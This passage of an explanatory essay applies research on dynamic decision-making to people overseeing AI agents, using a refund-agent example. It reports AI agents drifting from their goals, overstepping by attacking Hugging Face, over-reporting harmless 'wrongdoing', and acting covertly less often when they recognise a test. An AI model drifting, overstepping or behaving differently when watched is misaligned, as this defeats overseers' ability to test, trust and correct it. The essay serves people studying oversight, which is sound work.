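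*Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 follow-up to that experiment, found that newer models largely resisted the same pressure. But many of them drifted when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted and made to continue it. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

The follow-up suggests that switching to a stronger model, a common remedy, may not correct an agent's behavior. If the refund agent has become too generous and the new model takes over its notes, the new model may be too generous as well. This is an extrapolation from simulated trading, and both studies measured how agents behave, not whether a person watching them would notice a change.

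### When experience protects an overseer

Microworld research gives some reason to think that people can learn about a changing system without operating it. In *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment*, Osman and Speekenbrink (2012) had some participants learn stable and unstable systems by controlling an outcome and others by predicting it. In the first study, of 60 people, those who had only made predictions could control the system as well as those who had practiced control, after a short period of familiarization. But across both studies, the controllers had an overall advantage. This partly answers Bainbridge's worry about operators who only watch, though a laboratory task is much easier to learn than a plant.

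Watching a system rather than interacting with it might help an overseer notice change. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, people who interacted with a changing environment perceived it as more stable than people who only observed the same evidence. A manager who instructs an AI agent all day could therefore be slower to suspect a change than a colleague who only reads its log. The experiment did not involve overseeing an AI, so this idea needs a direct test.

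People may also misjudge how they adapt. *Approaches to Learning to Control Dynamic Uncertainty* (Osman, Glass and Hola, 2015) compared highly and moderately uncertain systems. Participants in the highly uncertain system generally reported relying more on actions they already knew to work, but a model fitted to their choices showed no such difference. If overseers describe their own strategies no better, interviews will be weak evidence of whether they change their habits after an update.

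Telling people about a change appears to help them adapt to it. Osman, Glass and Hola note that in simple choice tasks people learn changing rewards more slowly than fixed ones, and usually speed up only when someone explicitly signals the change. So when a supplier replaces a model without notice, the manager learns less from experience than they could. A general warning that the agent might change at any time is a poor substitute for notice of each change. In *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior*, people who wrongly expected a stable environment to be volatile switched more often and chose less accurately. A dated notice of each update, with a list of the old claims on which the new model's verdicts differ, would help the manager more.

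## Time pressure and systems faster than their overseers

Being alerted to a change helps only if there is time to act on it. Suppose a fraud ring starts automatically filing claims for 39 euros each, and the refund agent pays ten a minute. An alarm reaches the manager after 5 minutes. She needs 20 minutes to work out from the log that the claims are false, and another minute to switch off the agent. In those 26 minutes, the agent has paid out 10,140 euros.

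### Speed mismatch and time pressure

Speed mismatch compares how quickly a system can do damage with how quickly a person can prevent it:

speed mismatch = (time to notice + time to understand + time to act) ÷ time until the damage becomes unacceptable

If the shop can afford to lose 3,900 euros, the manager has 10 minutes but needs 26, so the ratio of time needed to time available is 2.6. When the ratio is above 1, she will be too late even if she makes no mistakes. If the agent paid only two claims a minute, she would have 50 minutes, and the ratio would fall to 0.52.

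A person is under time pressure when she can still keep up but has little time to spare. With 30 minutes, the manager could stop the fraud if she responded to the alarm promptly and read the log only once. Practice and clearer displays can help someone under time pressure, but they help with a speed mismatch only if they shorten her response enough to bring the ratio below 1.

A system that changes slowly can also do damage before its overseer notices. When the agent's average payment rose by 10 cents a week, a cumulative sum chart didn't raise the alarm until week 15, by which time the shop had lost 12,000 euros. Almost all of the delay was in detecting the change, since the manager could have acted within a minute.

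A late response does even more harm when the damage spreads, as it did in Brehmer's simulated forest. If a fire spreads outward at a steady speed, the burned area grows with the square of the time, so a response that takes twice as long allows four times the damage. A fire chief can make up for a late start by sending more units, but the refund manager can't, because she can only switch the agent off once.

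### Starting too late

In *Decision making in a dynamic task environment*, Kerstholt (1992) studied what people do when a system speeds up. Students watched the fitness of a simulated runner fall on a graph. A third of the declines came from dehydration, overheating or strain on the heart, and the runner would collapse without the right treatment. In the rest, the runner would recover unaided. Students could ask for information about the cause, which took time or cost money. Kerstholt didn't tell them how many of the declines were harmless.

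The runner's fitness took 200, 100 or 50 seconds to fall from 100 to zero. Twenty students took part in each of two experiments.

| | 200 seconds | 100 seconds | 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous declines handled correctly, first experiment | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| Dangerous declines handled correctly, second experiment | 97% | 87% | 76% |
| Seconds from learning the cause to treating it, first experiment | 12.7 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
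| Seconds from learning the cause to treating it, second experiment | 13.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Even at the highest speed, students had enough time to check all three causes and treat one. Based on a pilot experiment, Kerstholt assumed that each request for information would take 5 seconds and a treatment 10, so this would take 25 of the 50 seconds available. But a student who waited until fitness had fallen to 25 had only 12.5 seconds left, so the system was then too fast for the student to complete even one check and a treatment.

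Students worked faster under pressure, and their doses were no less accurate. Most collapses happened because they started asking for information too late. In the first experiment, they started at the same fitness level however fast the runner's fitness declined, and they were usually still asking when the runner collapsed. A bonus for saving time may have encouraged them to wait, so in the second experiment Kerstholt charged them 5 guilders for a collapse and at most half a guilder for a piece of information. They then started earlier when the decline was faster, but still not early enough. She calculated that checking at fixed levels of 75, 50 and 25 would have cost them 0.17 guilders on average at the highest speed, compared with the 1.18 they actually lost.

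The comparison is a little harsh on the students, since it assumes perfect doses and they received no feedback on their earnings. Waiting also made some sense because two out of three declines needed no treatment. An overseer whose alarms are mostly false has the same reason to wait. A sudden burst of refund claims usually has an innocent cause, such as a faulty batch of goods, so the manager will want to read the log before acting.

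She could instead pause the agent first and read the log afterwards. The ratio would then exclude the 20 minutes she needs to understand the problem, and would drop from 2.6 to 0.6. The students couldn't act first, because they had to know the cause to choose a treatment. Pausing first works for refunds, where a false alarm makes honest customers wait briefly, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation.

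Training only partly remedies the effects of time pressure. Kerstholt (1994), in *Het effect van training op de selectie van een beslisstrategie*, found that high time pressure made people worse at combining information only if they had minimal training. But training without instructions on how to approach the task did not lead people to the best strategy. An overseer may therefore need an explicit rule about when to pause an agent, as well as practice in diagnosing faults.

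### Slow practice for fast systems

People who will have to control a fast system may perform better if they practice at a slower speed. Gonzalez, in *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games*, describes an experiment in which 33 students ran a simulated water plant. They opened and closed pumps, at most five at a time, to move water through a network of tanks before a series of deadlines. They practiced for two days and took a test at full speed on the third. One group practiced at full speed, in twelve trials of 8 minutes. The other had four trials of 24 minutes, with the same events at a third of the speed. The slow group did better on the test, although it had practiced for the same total time and completed far fewer trials.

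Gonzalez explains this with her theory that people decide by recalling similar situations. At a slower pace, they can compare more options and remember more situations and their outcomes. They can draw on these memories later, when they have no time to think.

*Learning Under High Cognitive Workload* (Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere, 1999) appears to report the same experiment in more detail. The benefit went mainly to students with low scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning, while high scorers did well after either kind of practice. The researchers also compared each decision with a standard scheduling rule, which gives priority to the tank with the least time to spare. The students who learned most followed this rule less and less closely. That fits the idea that they were relying on remembered situations, but it doesn't show what they used instead of the rule.

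Gonzalez's *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making*, a companion experiment, tested whether distraction does the same harm as speed. Each of 51 students practiced fast, slowly, or slowly while also watching gauges and answering radio calls. Only those who practiced slowly and without distraction did significantly better in the fast test than in practice. But the effect was modest. Students moved 84% of the water on time during practice and 88% in the test, while a program that picked pumps at random but never left one idle moved 83%.

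The refund manager could apply this by replaying the log of an old fraud at reduced speed, while doing no other work, and deciding at each point whether to pause the agent. Nobody in these experiments supervised an AI, and the fast plant ran only three times as fast as the slow one. Slow practice might shorten the 20 minutes she needs to understand an alarm, but it would not help with an agent that can do all its damage in seconds.

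### One overseer and several agents

An overseer who can keep up with one agent may not keep up with ten. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to correct it. If an agent can safely run alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, fan-out, the number of agents one person can oversee, is 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or 6, because the overseer has time for five others while the first works alone.

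This is an upper limit that assumes the agents need her one after another, never two at once. If they need her at unpredictable times, some will have to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times still average 20 and 4 minutes but vary at random, both following an exponential distribution.

| Agents | Average wait for attention | Share of her time spent attending to agents |
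|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 minutes | 32% |
| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 47% |
| 4 | 2.6 minutes | 60% |
| 5 | 4.0 minutes | 72% |
| 6 | 5.7 minutes | 81% |

With six agents, the overseer is idle for almost a fifth of her time, yet an agent that needs her waits nearly 6 minutes on average. Her employer might see this idle time and give her a seventh agent. A robot that gets stuck usually does no further harm while it waits, but an AI agent that has misunderstood its instructions may keep acting on them.

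Switching also takes time. If she needs 2 minutes to recall what an agent was doing before she can help it, interaction time rises to 6 minutes, and fan-out falls to four. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added such delays to a model of one person supervising several drones. The model's estimate of how many drones the person could handle fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from lost situation awareness, when the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention.

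The formula no longer applies when the agents go wrong at the same time, which is likely if they all run on the same model and the supplier has just updated it. The last of six agents would then wait 20 minutes while she dealt with the other five. She would need a control that pauses all of them at once.

An AI agent's neglect time is also hard to know. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude seemed to do well at first, finding suppliers and adjusting its stock to what employees wanted. By the end of the month it had lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", the business did much better in its own offices.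 At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a game console. An overseer who had worked out a safe neglect time at Anthropic would have been wrong to rely on it at the *Journal*.

### Forty-five minutes and nine days

On August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending unintended stock orders when the market opened at 9:30. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the software kept sending them for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a firm that could bear a loss of $50 million would have had about 5 minutes to react.

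Knight could have had much more time than that. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. If someone had read and understood the first one, Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened. Once the orders had started, one attempted repair made the problem worse.

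In the second case, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | The attack begins | 0 |
| July 13 | The attack ends | 2 |
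| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | 9 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 |

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, was one of the investigators. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. A person spending 10 seconds on each item would need about 194 hours, nearly five working weeks, to review them all.

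These dates record when companies established and announced what had happened, which takes longer than noticing that something is wrong, so they don't measure how fast an attentive overseer could have responded. An overseer can also stop an evaluation without reading every message. But the attack had been over for a week when OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, so containment could only prevent further attacks. Knight's own staff did end the damage there, although far too late.

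### Ways to gain time

An automatic limit acts without waiting for anyone to understand the problem. The refund agent could pause itself after 100 payments in an hour, which would hold the loss from the fraud ring to 3,900 euros however long the manager took. The spending limit in the beer game also reduced the cost of the worst runs. But someone has to choose the number, and a limit of 100 might stop the agent every day in the weeks after Christmas. If the manager then raises it to 1,000 and forgets to lower it in February, the limit won't stop the fraud ring, because the ring makes only 600 payments an hour.

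Slowing the system down gives people more time to respond, and Kerstholt's students provide some evidence that this helps. On average across the two experiments, they handled over 95% of the slowest dangerous declines correctly, compared with 77% of the fastest. But slower operation also gives up some of what the company wanted from automation. A less disruptive option is to let the agent decide at full speed and delay only the effect. If the shop held every refund for a day before sending the money, the manager could cancel a whole night's false payments in the morning, though honest customers would wait a day longer. A trading firm couldn't do this, because prices would have moved by the time it confirmed an order.

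Approval requests go further, because the agent can't take the step until a person responds. This removes the speed mismatch for that step but makes the person the slowest part of the process. Suppose 50 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, so that approving everything would require 50,000 decisions. If the agents asked only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's data, there would still be 400 requests a day. One reviewer spending a minute on each would need 6 hours and 40 minutes, and any unanswered requests would pile up while the agents waited.

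Requests on this scale can cause approval fatigue. Anthropic's paid testers grew less careful as a session went on. Asking less often should therefore help, though perhaps not much, since they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. People may take a request more seriously if they see only a few a day and each is for an action they can't undo. The experiment didn't test this, because it mixed the dangerous commands with many routine ones.

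The law doesn't settle how much time an overseer must have. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this approach suits agents poorly, because companies build them to work largely without people. They add that the Act doesn't necessarily classify an agent as high-risk, and that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. A stop button on the refund agent could satisfy a requirement that people be able to interrupt it, even if the manager pressed the button 16 minutes too late.

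Requiring approval only for irreversible steps would not stop the fraud ring either. A 39-euro refund is hard to recover once paid, but nobody would want to approve every one, so the shop would still need to limit the number or total value of refunds.

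## Controlling a system without understanding it, and learning its structure by testing

An hourly limit on refunds protects the shop even if the manager doesn't know why the agent pays one claim and refuses another. People control many systems this way, knowing what works but not why. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) studied this kind of control with very small microworlds, the best known of which is a sugar factory that follows a single equation.

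### The sugar factory

In each round, the player sets the number of workers and tries to keep the factory's output at 9,000 tons. If we count workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, both range from 1 to 12, and the equation is:

output = 2 × workforce − last output + noise

The noise moves the output one step up or down in about two-thirds of the rounds. If a result falls outside the range, the program uses the nearest limit.

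A player who wants an output of 9 will naturally try a workforce of 9. This works if the output is already 9, because 2 × 9 − 9 = 9, but the factory starts at 6. The table leaves out the noise and compares a constant workforce with the better rule of setting the workforce halfway between the last output and the target, rounded down.

| Round | Constant workforce | Output | Workforce under the rule | Output |
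|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 | | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

With a constant workforce, an output that starts 3 too low keeps alternating between 3 too high and 3 too low. The rule settles at 8 instead of 9 because twice any workforce is an even number, so here an even output leads to another even output. The experimenters counted 8, 9 and 10 as on target.

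In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995), 38 students played two blocks of 30 rounds. On average, they were on target in 7.6 rounds of the first block and about 9 of the second. If the noise goes up and down equally often, choosing at random would hit the target in about 4 rounds out of 30, and following the rule would hit it in about 25. Most of the students had learned something useful but had not worked out the equation.

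### Skill that people can't explain

Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. A typical question was what the factory would produce if its last output was 6,000 tons and the player now hired 900 workers. Explaining the system to people improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they played.

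Broadbent and colleagues concluded that people have two ways of learning, one of which produces knowledge they can't easily put into words. Buchner and colleagues object that people who control the simulated factory well keep it near the target, so they see less of its other behavior and can't answer questions about that behavior. In *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, Marescaux (1997) also finds little evidence for a strong split between the two kinds of knowledge.

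Gonzalez's theory is based on recalling similar situations, which may also explain how people control a system they don't understand. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (2017) gives the example of a player who remembers hitting the target by hiring 700 workers after an output of 6,000 tons. A computer model that chooses from such memories, with only two general rules added, closely matches the results of human players.

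### An overseer who steers by habit

Suppose the refund manager has found that when payouts rise, adding "Check electronics carefully" to the agent's instructions brings them down. She doesn't know whether the agent now examines claims more closely, asks for more photographs or simply refuses more people. In an ordinary month she may not need to know, and adding the instruction is quicker than investigating.

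No experiment has tested how well such habits serve people who oversee AI, but the factory players had better conditions for forming them than the manager does. They saw each result immediately and met similar situations repeatedly. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* identifies both conditions as essential for learning from remembered cases. The manager gets feedback late and infrequently, so she has few cases to remember and may connect some of them with the wrong result.

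Habits are least reliable in new situations. If the target changes to 3,000 tons, remembering that 700 workers were right after an output of 6,000 tons no longer helps, but the rule of going halfway between the last output and the target still applies. Similarly, the manager's sentence about electronics may do nothing against a fraud ring that claims for clothes.

Successful control can also prevent people from learning about the rest of the system. Buchner and colleagues counted the different combinations of previous output, workforce and next output that each student saw. In the second block, students who hit the target more often tended to see fewer combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who saw fewer combinations tended to answer fewer questions correctly (0.37). By analogy, a manager who always keeps refunds near the budget may know little about how the agent behaves when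 refunds far exceed it, which she would need to know in a crisis.

But seeing more of a system doesn't guarantee that people learn more about it. In a second experiment, some students kept the same target for three blocks while others got a new one in each block. The students with changing targets saw about 40 different transitions on average, compared with 31 for the others. Buchner and colleagues had expected the students with changing targets to answer more questions correctly, but they got only 8.2 of 24 right, compared with 9.7 for the others.

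A habit is also hard to pass on. If the manager can't explain why her sentence works, her successor won't know when to stop using it. Marescaux's conclusion suggests that the manager may be able to explain more than she thinks when someone asks about specific cases. She could also write down what she did in each situation and what followed. This record would pass on her experience, but it would still be a poor guide to situations she had never met. Berry and Broadbent's results suggest that her successor should also practice on old cases and explain each decision aloud.

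### Changing one input at a time

People who want to know how a system works have to plan what they change. Funke, in *Solving Complex Problems*, describes a microworld called SINUS, in which players control imaginary creatures on a distant planet. The creatures have nonsense names, so players can't rely on what they already know. If we call the three inputs A, B and C and the three outputs X, Y and Z, the system follows these equations:

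X(next) = 10 × A + X

Y(next) = 3 × C + Y + 0.2 × Z

Z(next) = 2 × B + 0.5 × C + 0.9 × Z

Suppose all three outputs start at 100 and the player can return to this point after every test. The table shows the outputs after one round.

| Test | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs at 0 | 100 | 120 | 90 |
| Only A at 10 | 200 | 120 | 90 |
| Only B at 10 | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Only C at 10 | 100 | 150 | 95 |

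Comparing each row with the first shows that A raises X by 100, B raises Z by 20, and C raises Y by 30 and Z by 5. Dividing these figures by 10 gives the weights in the equations. If the player had set both B and C to 10, Z would have been 25 higher than without them, and nobody could have told how much each contributed.

The first row shows that Y rises by 20 and Z falls by 10 when the player changes nothing. A player who skipped this test would compare the last row with the starting values and conclude that C lowers Z by 5, when in fact it raises Z by 5.

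The player learns more by leaving the inputs at 0 for several rounds. Over three rounds, Y rises by 20, 18 and 16.2, while Z starts those rounds at 100, 90 and 81, so Y gains a fifth of Z each time. After only one round, the player couldn't have ruled out that Y was simply growing by 20% a round. The refund manager needs periods in which she changes nothing for the same reason. If she tightens a rule every January, when claims fall anyway after the Christmas returns, every rule will appear to reduce claims.

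People who control the inputs won't necessarily use them this way. Funke and a colleague had 32 students either intervene in SINUS or only observe it. The students who intervened were later better at controlling it than the observers, but seemed to know less about it.

Varying one input at a time works well on SINUS because the effects of the inputs add up. The method can miss an effect that occurs only when two inputs are combined. Suppose the refund agent skips its fraud check only when a claim is under 40 euros and the customer also threatens a bad review. If the manager starts with a large claim from a polite customer and changes one detail at a time, she will never see the agent skip the check. Testing every combination would reveal it, but ten yes-or-no details would require 1,024 tests instead of 11.

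### Exploring with and without a target

In *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure*, Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996) studied whether having a target hinders learning. Participants controlled a simulated tank in which the temperature, salt, oxygen and current affected the numbers of four kinds of sea animals. Some participants knew from the start which numbers they had to reach, while others first explored the tank without a target.

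Both groups later reached the target about equally well. But the people who had explored freely knew more about how the tank worked, and they did better when the target changed. The researchers argue that a target encourages people to reduce the gap between the current state and the target, whereas people without one are more likely to test ideas about the system.

*Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008) found that goals had the same effect on people who learned by watching as on people who learned by acting. This suggests that overseers who can't experiment on a live operation could learn more from its records by studying them without a target in mind.

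Open exploration is a disadvantage if people don't find the rule. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman had participants predict how a balance scale would tip. An open goal helped some of them discover the rule, but among those who never did, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on difficult problems.

If the refund manager investigates the agent only when payouts exceed the budget, she will probably stop at the first change that lowers them. She may learn more from an afternoon of testing the agent on old claims, with no payout target to meet. But if payouts are out of control that day, she should lower them first.

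### A school test that recorded every click

PISA, an international survey of 15-year-old students, included a problem-solving test in 2012. *Statistical Analysis of Complex Problem-Solving Process Data* describes one of its tasks, Climate Control, in which students moved three sliders on an unfamiliar air conditioner and watched the temperature and humidity. They then drew lines to show which sliders affected temperature and which affected humidity. The computer recorded every action, and Han, He and von Davier (2019), in *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data*, analyzed the records of 30,224 students from 42 countries and economies.

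Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati had earlier searched the records for students who varied one slider at a time. *Investigating the Predictive Performance of Process Data and Result Data* reports their finding that using this strategy correlated strongly with success on the task and on the whole problem-solving test. Countries where more students used it also tended to have higher scores.

The difference was large among 1,399 Finnish ninth graders who took a similar task about training a handball team. Of the 666 who changed each input at least once while holding the others constant, 523 (79%) solved the task. Of the 733 who did not, only 21 (3%) solved it. In another analysis of Finnish students, those who sometimes changed nothing and just watched the system also did better.

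These figures don't prove that the strategy caused the success. Able students may be more likely both to know the strategy and to draw the right conclusions from the results. The 143 Finnish students who used it and still failed show that good tests are not enough. The tasks also suited the strategy much better than an AI agent would, because they had only a few links and the results appeared immediately and without noise.

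### When the same claim gets different verdicts

People who test AI models often use the same basic method, changing the input and observing how the model's behavior changes, without looking inside it. In Anthropic's Petri, a tool released in 2025, one AI agent holds long test conversations with a model and another model grades them. In some tests, the model being tested discovered wrongdoing at an invented company, and the researchers varied details such as how serious the wrongdoing was. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The models were apparently reacting partly to the kind of story they were in, which tests using only serious wrongdoing could not have revealed.

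The refund manager can submit the same claim with and without a photograph. If the agent always gave the same verdict on the same claim, one run of each version would be enough to show whether the photograph changes the verdict. But suppose the agent approves the claim 70% of the time without the photograph and 80% of the time with it. If she runs each version once, she has a 62% chance of getting the same verdict twice and a 14% chance of getting approval only without the photograph, which would wrongly suggest that the photograph hurts the claim. She would need about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

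Software can run even 580 small claims quickly, whereas nobody could speed up 580 months in a real town. Repetition is much less practical for agents that work for hours or interact with other agents, because each run takes more time and computation, and small early differences can grow, as they did in the identical beer games that Long and colleagues ran.

### Language models as explorers

With dozens of details to vary and hundreds of runs for each, the manager would probably leave the testing to a language model. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied how well these models explore an unknown system, using a task from child psychology in which a machine switches on when the right objects are placed on it.

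The models reliably worked out machines that any one of several objects could switch on, but had trouble with machines that needed two objects together, even when the evidence was just as good. Human adults have a similar bias. A model that tests the refund agent could therefore overlook the combination of a small claim and a threatened bad review. The manager would also miss it if she changed only one detail at a time. Having the model list possible explanations and then eliminate them one by one reduced the bias.

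*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the open exploration in Vollmeyer's experiment. People and models explored small simulated worlds without a target, then had to predict what would happen, make plans or notice that the rules had changed. The 517 human participants did better than the three leading models tested. Newer models explore unfamiliar environments far better, so neither study shows the limits of current models. Models may still have acquired the bias against combined causes from human writing, so it is worth checking for.

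### Agents that remember earlier tests

When an agent keeps notes, the first test can affect the second and make a comparison between them misleading. If the manager submits a claim without a photograph and then the same claim with one, the agent may refuse the second as a duplicate. She might then conclude that photographs make approval less likely.

She can avoid this by running each test on a fresh copy of the agent and its notes, then deleting the copy. Every test then starts from the same point, which Lohhausen's mayors could not arrange. Deleting the notes before testing would also keep one test from affecting the next, but it could hide the problem she is looking for. For example, a test without the weaker agent's record would have missed most of the drift that *Inherited Goal Drift* found in newer models.

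The manager can use copies of the agent to learn how it treats a claim without a photograph, but not how many honest customers will give up when it asks for one, because she can't copy the customers. To find out, she could apply the new rule to a random half of her customers for a month and compare the two halves. The comparison will be less reliable if customers in one half hear about the rule from those in the other, and all her results may become outdated when the agent changes again.

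### Agents that recognize a test

The factory's equation was the same whether or not an experimenter was watching, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both recognized tests of agents more easily than tests of ordinary chat.

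AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In the tests, the training reduced OpenAI o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the tests.

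Some of the manager's tests can still be useful. Suppose the refund agent is stricter with claims that look invented. If this lowers its approval rate equally with and without a photograph, her comparison will still show the photograph's effect correctly, but she will underestimate how much the agent overpays on real claims. If the agent checks photographs only when a claim looks invented, the comparison will be wrong too.

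To make the agent less likely to recognize the tests, she can use real claims from past months, with their original spelling mistakes and order numbers, and mix them with the day's live claims. She should also compare its verdicts on the test claims with those on similar live claims. If it approves 60% of the test claims but 75% of the live ones, and both samples are large, her tests are not measuring its everyday behavior. She would still need to find out whether the agent recognized the tests or the two sets of claims differed in some way she had overlooked.

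## Predictive displays and what-if simulations

The refund manager learns from her tests how the agent treats a claim today, but she would also like to know where refunds will stand in three weeks, when the results of today's decisions arrive. Engineers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1950s, mostly for people who steer submarines, aircraft and spacecraft. They developed the predictive display, which shows where a system is heading as well as where it is.

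### How a predictive display works

Suppose an operator has to keep the level in a tank from going above 100. The level is 90 and rises by 2 a minute. She can stop the rise by opening a valve, but the valve takes 5 minutes to work. A predictive display runs a model of the tank forward from the current level, much faster than real time, and draws the predicted path, which reaches 100 in 5 minutes. The operator can see that she must open the valve now, although the level still looks safe. A moment later, the display redraws the path from the new level.

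Goillau (1978), in *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks*, credits the idea to Charles Kelley and reports that one of Kelley's devices made 50 predictions a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. Resetting the model took one millisecond. In the remaining 19 milliseconds, the model ran 500 times faster than real time and so predicted the next 9.5 seconds.

A trend line shows only past levels, and extending it doesn't account for what the operator has already done. Three minutes after she opens the valve, the level is 96 and still rising by 2 a minute, so the extended line reaches 106 in another 5 minutes. She may then take unnecessary further action, much as players of the beer game reordered beer that was already on its way. A predictive display whose model includes the valve shows the level flattening at 100. Some simpler predictive displays do little more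 than extend the trend, while the most elaborate also account for outside influences such as wind.

In a what-if simulation, the operator tries an action on the model before taking it in the real system. For example, she could enter "open the valve in 2 minutes" and see the level peak at 104 without moving the real valve. Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, calls this exploratory prediction. He uses the term on-line prediction for a display that assumes the operator will leave the controls as they are, so she can explore an action only by taking it.

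Warner also describes supervisory prediction, which is closest to an overseer's job. An automatic controller steers the system and a person monitors it, so the display needs models of both the controller and the system. The refund manager would need one model of how the agent will decide and another of how customers will respond.

### When the model has the wrong rate

Suppose the tank's level is rising by 3 a minute, but the display's model still uses a rate of 2. The operator trusts the display and opens the valve when the level is 90.

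| Minutes after opening the valve | Actual level | Level predicted at the start | Peak the display now predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 93 | 92 | 101 |
| 2 | 96 | 94 | 102 |
| 3 | 99 | 96 | 103 |
| 4 | 102 | 98 | 104 |
| 5 | 105 | 100 | 105 |

The level passes 100 after 3 minutes and 20 seconds and peaks at 105. Each time the display redraws the path, it starts from the correct level but applies the same wrong rate to the remaining time. The forecast error therefore shrinks by 1 a minute and reaches zero only when the predicted time arrives.

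To stay within the limit, the operator should have opened the valve at 85, when the display predicted a harmless 95. This required a safety margin of 5, the error in the rate multiplied by the valve's delay. With a delay of 20 minutes, the same small error would require a margin of 20.

An error in the delay does similar harm. If the rate really is 2 but the model's valve delay is 3 minutes, the operator will wait until the level is 94, and it will peak at 104. Warner describes a similar problem in a study of automatic aircraft landing, where the aircraft overshot when the model responded faster than the aircraft did.

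### Submarines, spacecraft and distant vehicles

In Kelley's first laboratory test, people controlled a simulated high-speed submarine. According to Goillau, leveling out after a change of depth was simple with the predictive display and virtually impossible without it. In a simulated moon landing, a typist with a predictive display did better after a few tries than test pilots and astronauts without one. This is an anecdote about one typist, but a study of simulated night landings on an aircraft carrier suggests a similar effect. Pilots who knew the aircraft did better than those who didn't, but the two groups performed equally well when both had a predictive display.

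Warner's own experiment shows more precisely when prediction helps. Five students practiced for an hour a day over 13 days. They had to bring a moving point to a center line as quickly as possible and stop it there. Their control could push the point left or right at full force or not at all, so success depended on reversing the push at the right moment. They performed the task with exploratory prediction, on-line prediction and an ordinary display, under 36 combinations of starting conditions and control strength.

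Warner measured how much time each student still needed to finish when a perfect run would have ended. Students needed up to 1.3 seconds more with the ordinary display than with exploratory prediction, but the difference was almost zero under some conditions. Predictions helped most when students had to reverse the push several seconds before the end, and little when they had to think only a second ahead. The ordinary display came last in each block of trials, so its results benefited most from practice, but students may also have been tired by then. The sample was also small, at five students.

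The students did nearly as well with on-line as with exploratory prediction, probably because they could briefly try a push with little penalty. McCoy and Frost studied a simulated meeting of two spacecraft, where every trial on the real controls used fuel. People used 16 to 30% less fuel when they could see predictions for actions they hadn't yet taken. These results favor what-if simulation for AI agents whose mistakes are hard to undo.

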